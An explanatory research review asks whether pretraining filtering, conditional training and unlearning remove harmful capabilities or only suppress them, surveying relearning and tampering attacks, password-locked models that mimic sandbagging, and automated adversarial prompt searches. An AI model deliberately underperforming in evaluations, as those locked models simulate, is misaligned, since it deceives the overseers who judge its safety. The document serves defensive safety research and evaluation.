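# Do pretraining interventions remove harmful capabilities or only suppress them?

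## What it means to remove a capability and what it means to suppress it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the model, developers run the network over a very large corpus, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjust its numerical weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. The penalty for a poor prediction is called the loss. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

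A base model learns what helps it predict its training text, without anyone choosing each item. Encoding some chemistry helps it predict a chemistry textbook, and encoding how abusive people write helps it predict an abusive forum thread. Pretraining therefore produces both wanted and unwanted knowledge and habits. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe pretraining as giving models capabilities more or less indiscriminately, with later training only drawing them out into a form people can use.

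That later training includes safety training. Developers fine-tune the base model, meaning that they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, until it answers questions politely and refuses dangerous ones. But this training rewards a change in the output. A network can make this change with a small adjustment that turns certain requests into refusals, and nothing in the training objective pushes it to lose its knowledge of chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and co-authors (2023), who say that fine-tuning usually produces a "wrapper" over capabilities that stay largely the same. Attacks on models are consistent with this description. *Deep Ignorance* reports that several hundred steps of further fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing techniques for making models resistant to tampering. This is why there is interest in intervening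 earlier, during pretraining.

### "Can't" and "won't"

A capability is what a model can do when someone makes a reasonable effort to draw it out, whether or not the model does it by default. A propensity, also called a disposition or tendency, is what the model tends to do by default. Removal means the model lacks the knowledge, so drawing out the capability takes about as much effort as teaching it from scratch. Suppression means the knowledge is in the weights but seldom shows in the output. "Can't" and "won't" are shorthand for these two states, as long as "won't" isn't taken to imply that the model has a will.

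A model that lacks a capability and one that suppresses it can behave identically in tests. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that researchers use as a harmless stand-in for weapons-relevant knowledge. Suppose two models both score 25% on it, which is chance with four options per question, and both have an attack success rate of zero, meaning that they comply with none of the harmful requests in some test set. The first model was never trained on virology, while the second was trained on plenty of it and then trained further in a way that garbles its answers on the subject. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that researchers who compare only demonstrated behaviour may be unable to tell a latent capability from an absent one.

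Different papers use these terms differently, which causes some confusion. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses "removal" for taking the effect of particular training data out of a model, and "suppression" for keeping content out of its outputs. Both terms describe what a developer aims to do, whereas "can't" and "won't" describe the resulting model. Removal in the paper's sense doesn't guarantee "can't". In the paper's example, a developer could retrain an image model without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman, and the model might still produce something that resembles him, because it generalises from the rest of its training data. Deleting documents from a list is easy enough, but the developer has to test the model to find out whether the deletion produced "can't".

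### One document, filtered or tagged

A corpus of several hundred million documents might contain a web page that explains, in a dozen sentences, how a dangerous virus passes between mammals.

Data filtering scores each page with a keyword list or a classifier and excludes it from training if it fails a threshold. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) express this as a training objective. If the average score of a document's sentences is above the threshold, the objective is the log-probability that the model assigns to the document. Otherwise the objective is zero, and the document has no effect on the model's weights. The developer makes up for the lost volume by repeating the remaining documents. Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens, so most of a page may stay in the corpus while the model gets no training signal for predicting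 the hazardous words. With either method, how much hazardous knowledge the model lacks depends on how much it can learn from the remaining text.

Conditional training, also called conditional pretraining, keeps the page in the training data. In Korbak and colleagues' version, a scorer rates each sentence, and the developer puts a control token, a special symbol meaning "good" or "bad", in front of it. The model then trains on the whole sequence, including the symbols. In use, generation starts after the "good" symbol, so the output should resemble the text that followed that symbol in training. The dozen sentences about the virus still count toward the loss, so the weights shift to predict them. Korbak and colleagues intend the model to learn from undesirable text without imitating it. Tagging is therefore meant to suppress the capability ("won't"), and anyone who holds the weights can choose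 which symbol comes first.

Most experiments on these methods also compare them with unlearning, which is training done after pretraining to delete particular knowledge. The forget domain is the subject that researchers want the model not to know, and the retain domain is the set of subjects they want it to keep.

### Tests that look past the output

In a fine-tuning recovery test, researchers train the treated model on text from the forget domain and measure how much text it needs to match an untreated model. If the knowledge was still in the weights, the model should need only a little, because training only has to reconnect that knowledge to the output. After complete removal, it should need about as much as a model that was never exposed to the subject. Slow recovery is still ambiguous because badly run fine-tuning is also slow, so researchers have to check how reliably the test exposes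 hidden abilities by running it on models known to have them.

Benign fine-tuning trains a model on harmless, unrelated data, such as encyclopedia articles, that can't teach it virology. So if the model starts answering virology questions correctly again, the earlier treatment had only suppressed the knowledge. If it still fails, the knowledge may be absent, or recovering it may take a stronger method.

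Linear probes examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, instead of its output. Researchers record the activations while the model reads texts, then train a very simple classifier on them to predict some property of the texts. If the classifier can predict that property for texts it has not seen, the activations encode it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) applies this method to prompts that tell a model to avoid a concept. Probes recovered the concept with an AUC of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So we can infer little about what is active inside a model from its failure to mention a topic. Because a prompt forbidding a word usually contains the word, the study includes controls with indirect wording.

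What a probe result shows about removal depends on what the probe detects. A classifier that separates hazardous from harmless passages may be detecting vocabulary, and a model can represent the topic of a text without knowing the facts in it. Comparing the treated model with an otherwise identical untreated model is more informative. After complete removal, the probe should do no better than on a model with no exposure, and after mere suppression, it should do about as well as on the untreated model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison on models trained on protein sequences in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They left viral proteins out of pretraining, then fitted probes to predict which distant parts of a protein touch once it has folded. In the largest model, the probe's precision on viral proteins fell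 by a modest 2.8 percentage points, presumably because the model can learn much of what the probe needs from non-viral proteins.

The last test supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then posed them with and without the abstract. If removal has taken away the facts but left the reasoning intact, the model should fail without the abstract and pass with it, as their filtered models did. A model that has learned to garble the whole subject should do badly in both cases. The test also shows a limit of removal, since a model that lacks the facts can still help somebody who already has the documents or who connects it to a search tool.

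### Removal as a matter of cost

Any network that can learn can learn virology, so a filtered model will catch up if it is trained on enough papers. No method could therefore satisfy a definition of removal that requires the knowledge never to return. Researchers can instead measure how much data or computing power it takes to bring the treated model up to the level of an untreated one, and compare that with the amount needed by a model that has never been exposed to the subject. This comparison model can already read English and knows some general biology, so it needs much less training than a blank network would.

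Expressed as a ratio, a result near 1 indicates removal and one near 0 indicates suppression. The ratio can exceed 1 if the filtered model serves as the comparison. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a corpus and, at intervals during pretraining, also trained in reverse on some of the discarded documents, pushing the weights to predict them worse. At about one billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model on medical text. The model with added reverse training needed 2.09 million, about twenty times as many. Glarou and Jaggi call their method suppression, yet by this measure it makes the capability harder to recover than filtering alone does. The filtered model may have learned some medicine from the remaining text, the reverse training may have made medicine harder to learn,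 or both. A token count can't distinguish missing knowledge from greater difficulty in learning it.

Rathi and Radford ask how much less computing power an unfiltered training run would need to end up as bad at the subject as the filtered model, and call this factor the compute slowdown. It measures the size of the capability gap rather than the effort needed to close it, which is what a recovery test measures.

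Donoway and colleagues propose a way to estimate, in bits, how much usable information fine-tuning added to a model's weights. Before the model trains on each example, it predicts the answer, and the researcher records the surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. After training, the researcher subtracts the finished model's average surprise on new questions from each recorded figure and adds up the differences. The total is the estimate, called the excess description length.

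Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 four-option questions, where guessing gives a loss of 2 bits per question, and its loss ends at 0.5 bits. If the loss stays at 2 bits for the first ten questions and then drops to 0.5, the total excess over the final loss is 10 × 1.5, or 15 bits. If the loss falls steadily over all 1,000 questions, the excess averages 0.75 bits and totals about 750. Fifteen bits is far too little to hold a thousand separate facts, so the first model must already have had most of the knowledge. Real loss curves are harder to interpret because a model may learn the answer format from its first examples, and that early drop has little to do with the subject.

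### Public weights and arguments from inability

When a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, it can monitor requests, block some of them and control who fine-tunes the model. Suppression backed by these measures may be good enough. Once the weights are public, anyone can switch off the external filters and train the model further, and no one can recall the copies. Suppression then lasts only until someone chooses to undo it. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that developers have sometimes cited data filtering as a justification for releasing weights, which amounts to claiming that filtering removes the capability.

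Claims of this kind belong to safety cases, structured arguments from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates the kinds of argument with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, which is an inability argument, or because the robber does not steal, which is an argument from trustworthiness. An inability argument has to hold even if the weights are public and every restriction is removed. To support one, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways someone could cause harm with the model and designs safe proxy tasks for them. The developer then shows that the model fails those tasks even after fine-tuning on them.

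The weakest part of the case that a model lacks a capability is the assumption that testers tried hard enough to elicit it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) lists sufficient elicitation among the assumptions behind such a case. The tests must bring performance close to the model's ceiling, and the model must not be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI tried to meet this standard before it released the weights of its gpt-oss model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of o3, one of the company's closed models.

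Refusal training can't show that a system is incapable of harm, though it is sometimes used to argue this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives, as an example of an argument from intrinsic limits, a system that is not capable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and pairs this with the claim that alignment training enforces refusals. The second claim doesn't establish the first, because a system trained to refuse may still be able to cause harm.

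*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rest on a model's inability to cause unacceptable harm. Once models cross dangerous capability thresholds, developers will instead have to argue that the capabilities won't be used to cause such harm. Removing a capability might let developers keep arguing inability for one subject while the model improves at everything else. Taken literally, though, that argument fails for any model that can learn, because it could relearn what was removed. The argument therefore needs to specify the attacker's budget, skill and supply of data.

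How hard it is to restore a filtered capability depends heavily on the attacker. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the dataset is the harder part. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for producing the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover only harmless proxy material. They add that little is known about how the effort of building a hazardous dataset relates to what a model would learn from it.

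## Models with a known hidden ability: what fine-tuning recovery can show

Researchers check fine-tuning recovery tests on models in which they have hidden an ability themselves. They train a model until it has the ability, train it further until it no longer shows the ability, and then see whether fine-tuning brings it back. Ideally, they also build a control model that never had the ability.

### A thin wrapper, at least at first

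The "wrapper" description quoted earlier comes from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), in which Jain, Kirk and colleagues taught small transformers to count letters. One model learned mostly to count the a's in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get every answer right by counting the a's as before and adding one. It seems to have done this, because it did well on new strings with this pattern and badly on strings without it. The model no longer gave the number of a's but still computed it, as a linear probe showed by reading the number from its activations. Deleting the wrapper, a group of 5 to 15 neurons, made the model better at the old task and worse at the new one.

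The recovery test gave a less clear result. Jain and colleagues retrained such models on the old task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. If pretraining had included plenty of b-counting, the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. If it had included hardly any, as in the example above, the model needed about 3,000 steps, roughly 67% of the 4,500 needed by a control that had only ever learned to count b's. On its own, that ratio would look more like removal than suppression. But the control also needed larger weight updates, so step counts alone understate the real gap.

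The same group ran a more realistic version on models that write short, simple stories to order. They pretrained a model on stories with various features, fine-tuned it to stop writing plot twists, and then trained it to write them again. The control had never seen a story with a twist, which made it equivalent to a model with filtered pretraining data. According to an automatic classifier, one of the fine-tuned models and the control both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the figure was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. It was 69% and 44% after 300 steps, and 75% and 81% after 3,000. These numbers are rough, because nearly every percentage in the results is a multiple of one sixteenth. Each probably comes from about 16 stories, so a 25-point gap would be a difference of four stories. The loss is firmer evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned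 models reached a loss that the controls never reached.

Long fine-tuning can eventually erode the hidden ability too. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed models through much longer fine-tuning, including one pretrained on English and French passages and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had stopped writing French, but its activations for real French sentences began to resemble those for the same words in random order only after about 100 steps. When Luo and colleagues put French back into the training data before that point, the model recovered it immediately. After that point, it relearned French much less readily. In models trained on an artificial grammar, the internal change came orders of magnitude later than the change in output.

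Luo and colleagues explain the delay by how weights move during training. English-only data consistently lower the probability of French output, so those changes add up. On average, the data neither protect nor damage the model's knowledge of French, which erodes only through random noise in the updates. This erosion is slow because random steps mostly cancel out. If this explanation is right, halving the size of the updates should double the time to the first stage and quadruple the time to the second, and the grammar models fit that prediction. In two existing code-writing models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the two stages occurred separately only in limited cases.

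So the wrapper description applies to an early phase of fine-tuning. This also complicates building test cases, because a researcher who hides an ability with very long fine-tuning may start to destroy it.

### Abilities locked behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning would expose a model that performs below its ability in safety evaluations. They trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. A 7-billion-parameter coding model, for example, wrote code like a 1-billion-parameter model unless it got the password. The ability was certainly in the weights, because the password brought it out. The researchers then fine-tuned these models without using the password.

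Three of the tasks required long answers: writing code, solving maths problems and explaining faults in code. On these, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than 4. When explaining faults, though, the models stayed well below the level they reached with the password. One demonstration is too little to teach a network to program, but it can indicate which of two existing behaviours to use. Donoway and colleagues show in a toy model how a single example can remove a lot of uncertainty about which rule applies.

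Fine-tuning needed a few hundred examples to recover the hidden ability on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a long one and is easier to memorise. WMDP-Bio is also multiple-choice, so a recovery test that trains on only a handful of its questions could miss knowledge the model has.

Training on demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in the others too, even in models with a different password for each subject.

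Fine-tuning recovered less when the demonstrations came from a weaker model. The locked models ended up better than that model but often far below their own performance with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations like Anthropic's of its Claude 3 model, which relied on fine-tuning with demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to mark the model's own answers as right or wrong. It recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on maths, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward.

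Most of the locked models had learned the ability first and were locked later by fine-tuning, which might make the lock unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained tiny models, of 18 million parameters, on a toy task with the password in place from the first step. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that were locked afterwards, but still only a small number of demonstrations. The researchers compare this set-up to Korbak and colleagues' conditional training, which also marks good and bad text with different symbols from the start. If the comparison holds for large models, this kind of pretraining should still only suppress an ability, but the suppression should be somewhat harder to undo than a lock added by fine-tuning.

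Fine-tuning doesn't always fully recover a locked ability. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), one common form of fine-tuning brought two password-locked models to average accuracies of 39% and 21%, with large differences between runs, while other methods reached at least 50% with the same models. A tester who saw only the fine-tuning results might have concluded that most of the ability was missing.

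### Testing on facts that the training did not contain

Password-locked models avoid a problem with most recovery tests. If an unlearned model answers virology questions correctly after being trained on virology, a researcher can't be sure whether the training uncovered existing knowledge or added it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, get around this by using facts that the model is supposed to have forgotten and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They retrain the model on some of these facts and test it on the others. Since the retraining never supplies the test answers, if the model scores above chance, the information must have already been in its weights before retraining.

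Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of 100 four-option questions, each about the year of a different event. Unlearning lowers its score to 25%, which is chance. A second model also scores 25%, but it never saw any of the events. A researcher retrains both models on 80 of the questions until they answer all 80 correctly. Correct answers to these 80 can't show whether unlearning removed the years, because the retraining supplied them. On the other 20 questions, the second model can still only guess, and should get about 5 right. If unlearning only hid the years and retraining reversed that, the first model should get about 18 right. The chance of getting 18 or more by guessing is about one in 600 million.

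If the first model gets an intermediate score, such as 12 of the 20, it can probably answer about 9 questions without guessing and gets 3 of the remaining 11 right by chance. Before unlearning, it could answer about 17 without guessing. The test doesn't show whether the other 8 answers are gone or whether retraining failed to recover them.

Deeb and Roger used a model with 8 billion parameters, retraining on 628 facts and testing on 157. They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. In the main comparison, each method could reduce the model's accuracy on other subjects by at most 5%. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. A model that knows nothing would score 28% (5/18) on this measure in the example above, but 88%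 is far above any such baseline.

To check that retraining on some facts doesn't help with the others, they invented people with random birth years, retrained a model that had never seen any of them on some of these people, and tested it on the rest. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, not far above chance. To check that the method detects knowledge that is still present, they trained a model on such birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and did the unlearning in the second, so the knowledge had to still be in the weights. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

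Deeb and Roger found an exception when they taught a model the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. Two of the three methods left less than 35% of the accuracy recoverable, which is close to chance. They suspect that fine-tuned facts are more superficial than pretrained ones and so easier to delete. Tests that teach a model made-up facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look better than it is.

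Retraining a model on one fact can bring back another that has no logical connection with it. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. When a model was made to unlearn some of the personal details in a large collection of company emails, the forgetting spread to other details. Where it spread correlated with whether two items pushed the weights in similar directions during training (0.73), but not with who had written to whom (−0.04). Facts that are unrelated in content can therefore be linked in the network, and recovery presumably spreads through the same links.

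Deeb and Roger's pessimistic result may depend on the 5% loss of general performance they allowed. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack reversed only the forgetting that came after the method had begun to harm the model's general performance, and a loss as small as 0.1% could be enough to make later forgetting reversible. If so, careful unlearning could remove information for good, though a stronger attack might have recovered more. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies the held-out-facts test to newer methods and finds that the addition it proposes lowers held-out accuracy after retraining, even when the models compared start with nearly the same accuracy.

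Deeb and Roger acknowledge limits to their design. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass the test without removing any information. The test also works for separate facts but not for a skill like programming, which is hard to divide into pieces that don't help with one another.

### Identical outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned an ability removes that ability. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on English only. They call the English-only model the oracle, because it shows how a model behaves if it never learned Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both English and Korean text until the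 two models' probabilities were almost the same. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation.

Then they trained each model on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the oracle learned it slowly. A third model, which had started from random weights and been trained to copy the oracle in the same way, learned about as slowly as the oracle. The pattern was the same in a 300-million-parameter model where the forbidden subject was multiplication and division.

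All three models gave practically the same outputs before the Korean training, so no test of behaviour could have distinguished them, but the recovery test did. The third model had received Korean text as input during its imitation training, but its targets were the predictions of a network with no Korean ability, so it could learn little Korean from them.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the oracle with a model treated with ordinary unlearning, which a developer could more realistically have. A new network trained to imitate that model also resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model, in some cases nearly as well as one trained on filtered data. However, training another network takes more computing power. A variant that needs less starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. At its strongest setting, it matched perfect filtering in the small experiments with 60–80% of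 the computing power. On WMDP, with an existing 2-billion-parameter model, the variant slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attributed this to a very short distillation run.

### Fast and slow recovery

If a little training brings an ability back, and that training couldn't have taught it, then the ability was already in the weights, and no later experiment can overturn that. If the ability doesn't come back, someone else may succeed with better data or more effort. The best recovery anyone has achieved is therefore only a lower bound on the model's hidden ability.

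Fast recovery is strong evidence that a capability was suppressed rather than removed, but it is not proof. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs networks that contain no information about the missing data and still learn it in a single step. Learning speed depends on how the weights are arranged as well as on what they store. Such a network would still fail a test on facts held out of the fine-tuning data, because neither its weights nor that data would contain the answers. Fast recovery that extends to held-out facts is therefore close to conclusive evidence of suppression.

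Quick relearning doesn't show how much a model knew about a subject before fine-tuning, because even a little remaining knowledge could be enough. According to *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned the identifiers of medical terms more accurately when it already had some latent knowledge of them, probably because fine-tuning can strengthen a weak association more easily than it can create one.

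Developers who filter their pretraining data hope to see slow recovery, but results from unlearning suggest caution in interpreting it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps, and sometimes in one. The exception was TAR, a method designed to withstand tampering, for which only one of nine attacks raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 10 percentage points. But as *A Few Steps Further* (2026) recounts, other researchers had already repeated the original tests of TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise, under slightly different conditions and overturned the conclusions. Deeb and Roger also recovered the accuracy of a RepNoise model after a wide search for a training run that worked. *A Few Steps Further* adds that defences that hold against a short attack weaken when the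 same attack continues. Once the weights are public, the attacker chooses how long to train. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), which tested newer methods, nearly all WMDP-Bio performance returned after 200 steps, and none of the methods was robust.

The choice of training data matters as much as the amount. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model can look robust when the attacker has only retain-domain data, even though an attacker who also has forget-domain data can recover most of the forgotten content. One version of the attack recovered nothing from any model, including the control, so using it alone would have made every method look equally secure.

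Finally, low recovery is evidence of removal only if the model still works on other subjects, because a model may also fail to recover when it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects, and one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed.

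## Preference tags in pretraining: the 2023 conditional training experiments

Researchers first used conditional training to control style, putting a label at the start of each training document so that users could later request a particular kind of text. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues used labels to deal with unwanted text in a pretraining corpus, and found that the method worked substantially better when every sentence had its own label. They wanted to discourage the model from imitating undesirable text, not to make it ignorant of anything. They thought developers should keep such text because filtering it all out would reduce a model's abilities too much and might make it less robust.

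### From score to symbol

The experiments covered three kinds of unwanted output: offensive language, personal data such as email addresses and phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the PEP8 style guide. Each had its own automatic scorer. Detoxify, a classifier trained on human-labelled comments, estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. A detection program counted suspected items of personal data per character, and a style checker counted PEP8 violations per character.

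A program split each document into sentences, or each code file into lines, and put the "good" symbol before every piece whose score met a threshold and the "bad" symbol before the rest. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences without a symbol, because this slightly improved the model's general ability.

Korbak and colleagues set strict thresholds for the "good" symbol. In the discussion under a forum post about the paper, they explained that they had tended to reserve it for about the safest 5% of sentences. The rest got the "bad" symbol, so most "bad" text was ordinary. For personal data and code style they set the threshold at zero, so a single detected item or violation made a sentence or line "bad".

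To generate text, the researchers gave the model the "good" symbol and let it continue. The model would normally produce a new symbol before its next sentence, and that symbol might be "bad". To prevent this, they set the probability of both symbols to zero in the experiments on offensive language and personal data. In the code experiments, they blocked only the "bad" symbol, let the model write "good" before each new line, and deleted the "good" symbols afterwards.

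### One insult under two objectives

In ordinary pretraining, the objective for a document x is log π(x), where π(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the document. Training tries to make this number as large as possible, and the loss is the same number with its sign reversed. Filtering and conditional training each change the objective in one place:

- Filtering: L(x) = log π(x) if the document's average score passes the threshold, and 0 if it fails.
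- Conditional training: L(x) = log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ), where x₁ to xₙ are the document's sentences and c₁ to cₙ are their symbols.

In the toxicity experiments, the filter removed any document whose sentences had an average toxicity probability above 0.00078. For example, if the classifier, Detoxify, gave "The bus was late again" a probability of 0.0004 and "The driver is an idiot" 0.9, a document containing just those two sentences would average about 0.45. The filter would remove the whole document, so the model would not train on the harmless sentence either. A single sentence rated 0.9 would exclude any document of fewer than about 1,150 sentences, even if all the others were rated zero.

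For conditional training, the threshold for a single sentence was 0.00056. The first sentence gets the "good" symbol and the second gets "bad", and the objective is the sum of four terms:

- the log-probability of "good" at the start;
- the log-probability of the sentence about the bus, given "good";
- the log-probability of "bad", given everything so far;
- the log-probability of the sentence about the driver, given everything so far, including "bad".

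The last term rewards the model for predicting the insult. If the model gives "idiot" a probability of 1% after "The driver is an", the word contributes log 0.01, or −4.6. Raising the probability to 10% raises the contribution to −2.3. The formula doesn't subtract bad sentences or give them less weight, so it trains the model to predict "idiot" as strongly as it trains it to predict "late". The only difference is that the model predicts "idiot" after seeing the "bad" symbol.

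Korbak and colleagues want the model to learn from undesirable text without imitating it. In the forum post, they write that a model trained with tags "still learns representations from the entire training distribution, including from undesirable content", because it has to model all of that text.

### Toxicity, personal data and code style

All the models used the GPT-2 small architecture, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the amount that scaling research at the time recommended for that size. The models for offensive language and personal data were trained on 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public corpus, and the models for code on 1.5 million Python files. The researchers drew 4,096 unprompted samples from each model and rated them with the same scorers.

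The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with tags, about a thirteenth as high. These scores are average probabilities from the Detoxify classifier, so 0.0141 doesn't mean that 1.41% of the samples were offensive. Detoxify had also tagged the training text, which makes the test somewhat lenient because any offensive language it misses would be left out of both the tags and the scores. Still, the rarest and worst samples also improved, and the score was still falling when training ended.

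Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted output on all three tasks, and it beat tagging on code style. To measure how much each method reduced general ability, the researchers took text written by GPT-3 (or, for code, by a related OpenAI model) and checked how far their own models' predictions diverged from that model's. By this measure, filtering did the most damage on two of the three tasks, personal data and code style. Tagging offered the best trade-off between reducing unwanted output and preserving general ability on toxicity, and was among the best on the other two tasks.

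Filtering hurt the model's capabilities because it made the training data much less varied. Korbak and colleagues kept only the best-scoring 25% of documents and repeated them about four times to fill the training budget. A developer who removed a small specialist subject from a large corpus would lose far less variety.

Other tests of ability showed smaller differences. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model, the toxicity models averaged 72.1 with ordinary pretraining, 71.4 with tags and 71.0 with filtering. The personal-data models averaged 72.1, 72.5 and 71.4. Most of these gaps are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, filtering did better than tagging and was the only method that matched ordinary pretraining when the model had 100 attempts at each problem.

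Labels that give a document's source, rather than a classifier's toxicity rating, can have a similar effect. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained with such labels. When researchers put Wikipedia's address in the prompt, one of these models generated less toxic text, by the measure Korbak and colleagues had used. The address also reduced toxicity in a model trained without the labels, though by less. So a language model already adjusts its output to clues about a text's source, and training with labels makes one such clue more reliable.

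### Feedback throughout training or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether developers could get the same result with less tagged data by adding tags late in pretraining. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and trained them with feedback on the remaining tokens. Even the shorter of these runs used 10% of the pretraining tokens, far more than fine-tuning usually uses.

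Tagging from the start worked better than adding tags later, often by a wide margin. On personal data, the model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for tags in only the second half of training and 0.0023 for tags in only the last tenth. In the forum post, the researchers propose the "Fresh Start Hypothesis", that learning desirable behaviour is easier than forgetting undesirable behaviour, but they say they lack strong evidence for it.

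Another explanation for part of the gap is that the late-tagged models spent some of their training recovering from the addition of the two symbols. An ordinary model was trained without them, and adding them made it worse for roughly the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the shorter run.

The comparison measures how often the models produce unwanted text. A model trained with tags from the start may be better at separating wanted from unwanted text without having learned any less about the unwanted kind.

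### Prompts written to provoke

For a harder test, the researchers used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, to write prompts designed to draw out each kind of unwanted text. Over ten rounds, it generated new prompts based on those that had succeeded. It had access to each prompt's effect on the output but not to the tested model's weights.

The tagged and filtered models held up best overall. On offensive language and personal data, the tagged model's average score after ten rounds was still well below the ordinary model's after one. Tagging from the start also held up better than late tagging. On personal data, it took ten rounds to push the model tagged from the start to the score that a late-tagged model reached after one.

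But for every method that used feedback, each further round drew out more unwanted text, with no clear plateau by the tenth. Korbak and colleagues concluded that their models remained vulnerable to someone who could only send prompts, and were not safe in every setting.

Tagging looks less successful when measured by the single most effective prompts than by the averages. On toxicity, the best prompt against the ordinary model produced replies with an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the tagged model. But the tagged model's worst result was higher than the ordinary model's on personal data (0.058 against 0.036) and code style (0.71 against 0.41).

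These last two results don't show that the prompts drew out hidden knowledge. The detector counts anything that looks like personal data, including invented details, and the prompts that worked best on the tagged model were repetitive patterns that it could continue without memorising anyone's details. For code, the score covered the prompt as well as the reply, so a badly formatted prompt raised it directly. The steady rise in the averages doesn't show suppression either, since the filtered models showed the same rise and a model can pick up an offensive tone from the prompt itself.

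The position of the "good" symbol may also have hurt the tagged model's results. In these tests the symbol came before the hostile prompt, and the researchers blocked the "bad" symbol in the reply. The model therefore had to continue an offensive sentence labelled "good", a combination that would have been very rare in its training data.

A model usually receives its instructions and the text it is working on through the same input. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to fix this underlying problem. They replaced the two symbols with 844 features describing the content of the next stretch of text, and built a 3-billion-parameter model that reads these features through a separate channel, which the text can't write to. They steered the model towards a concept, then let an adversary try to remove the concept from the replies without making the replies worse. After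 an automated search for hostile prompts, their model kept 92% of its concept score, compared with 26% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an existing model steered with ordinary prompts.

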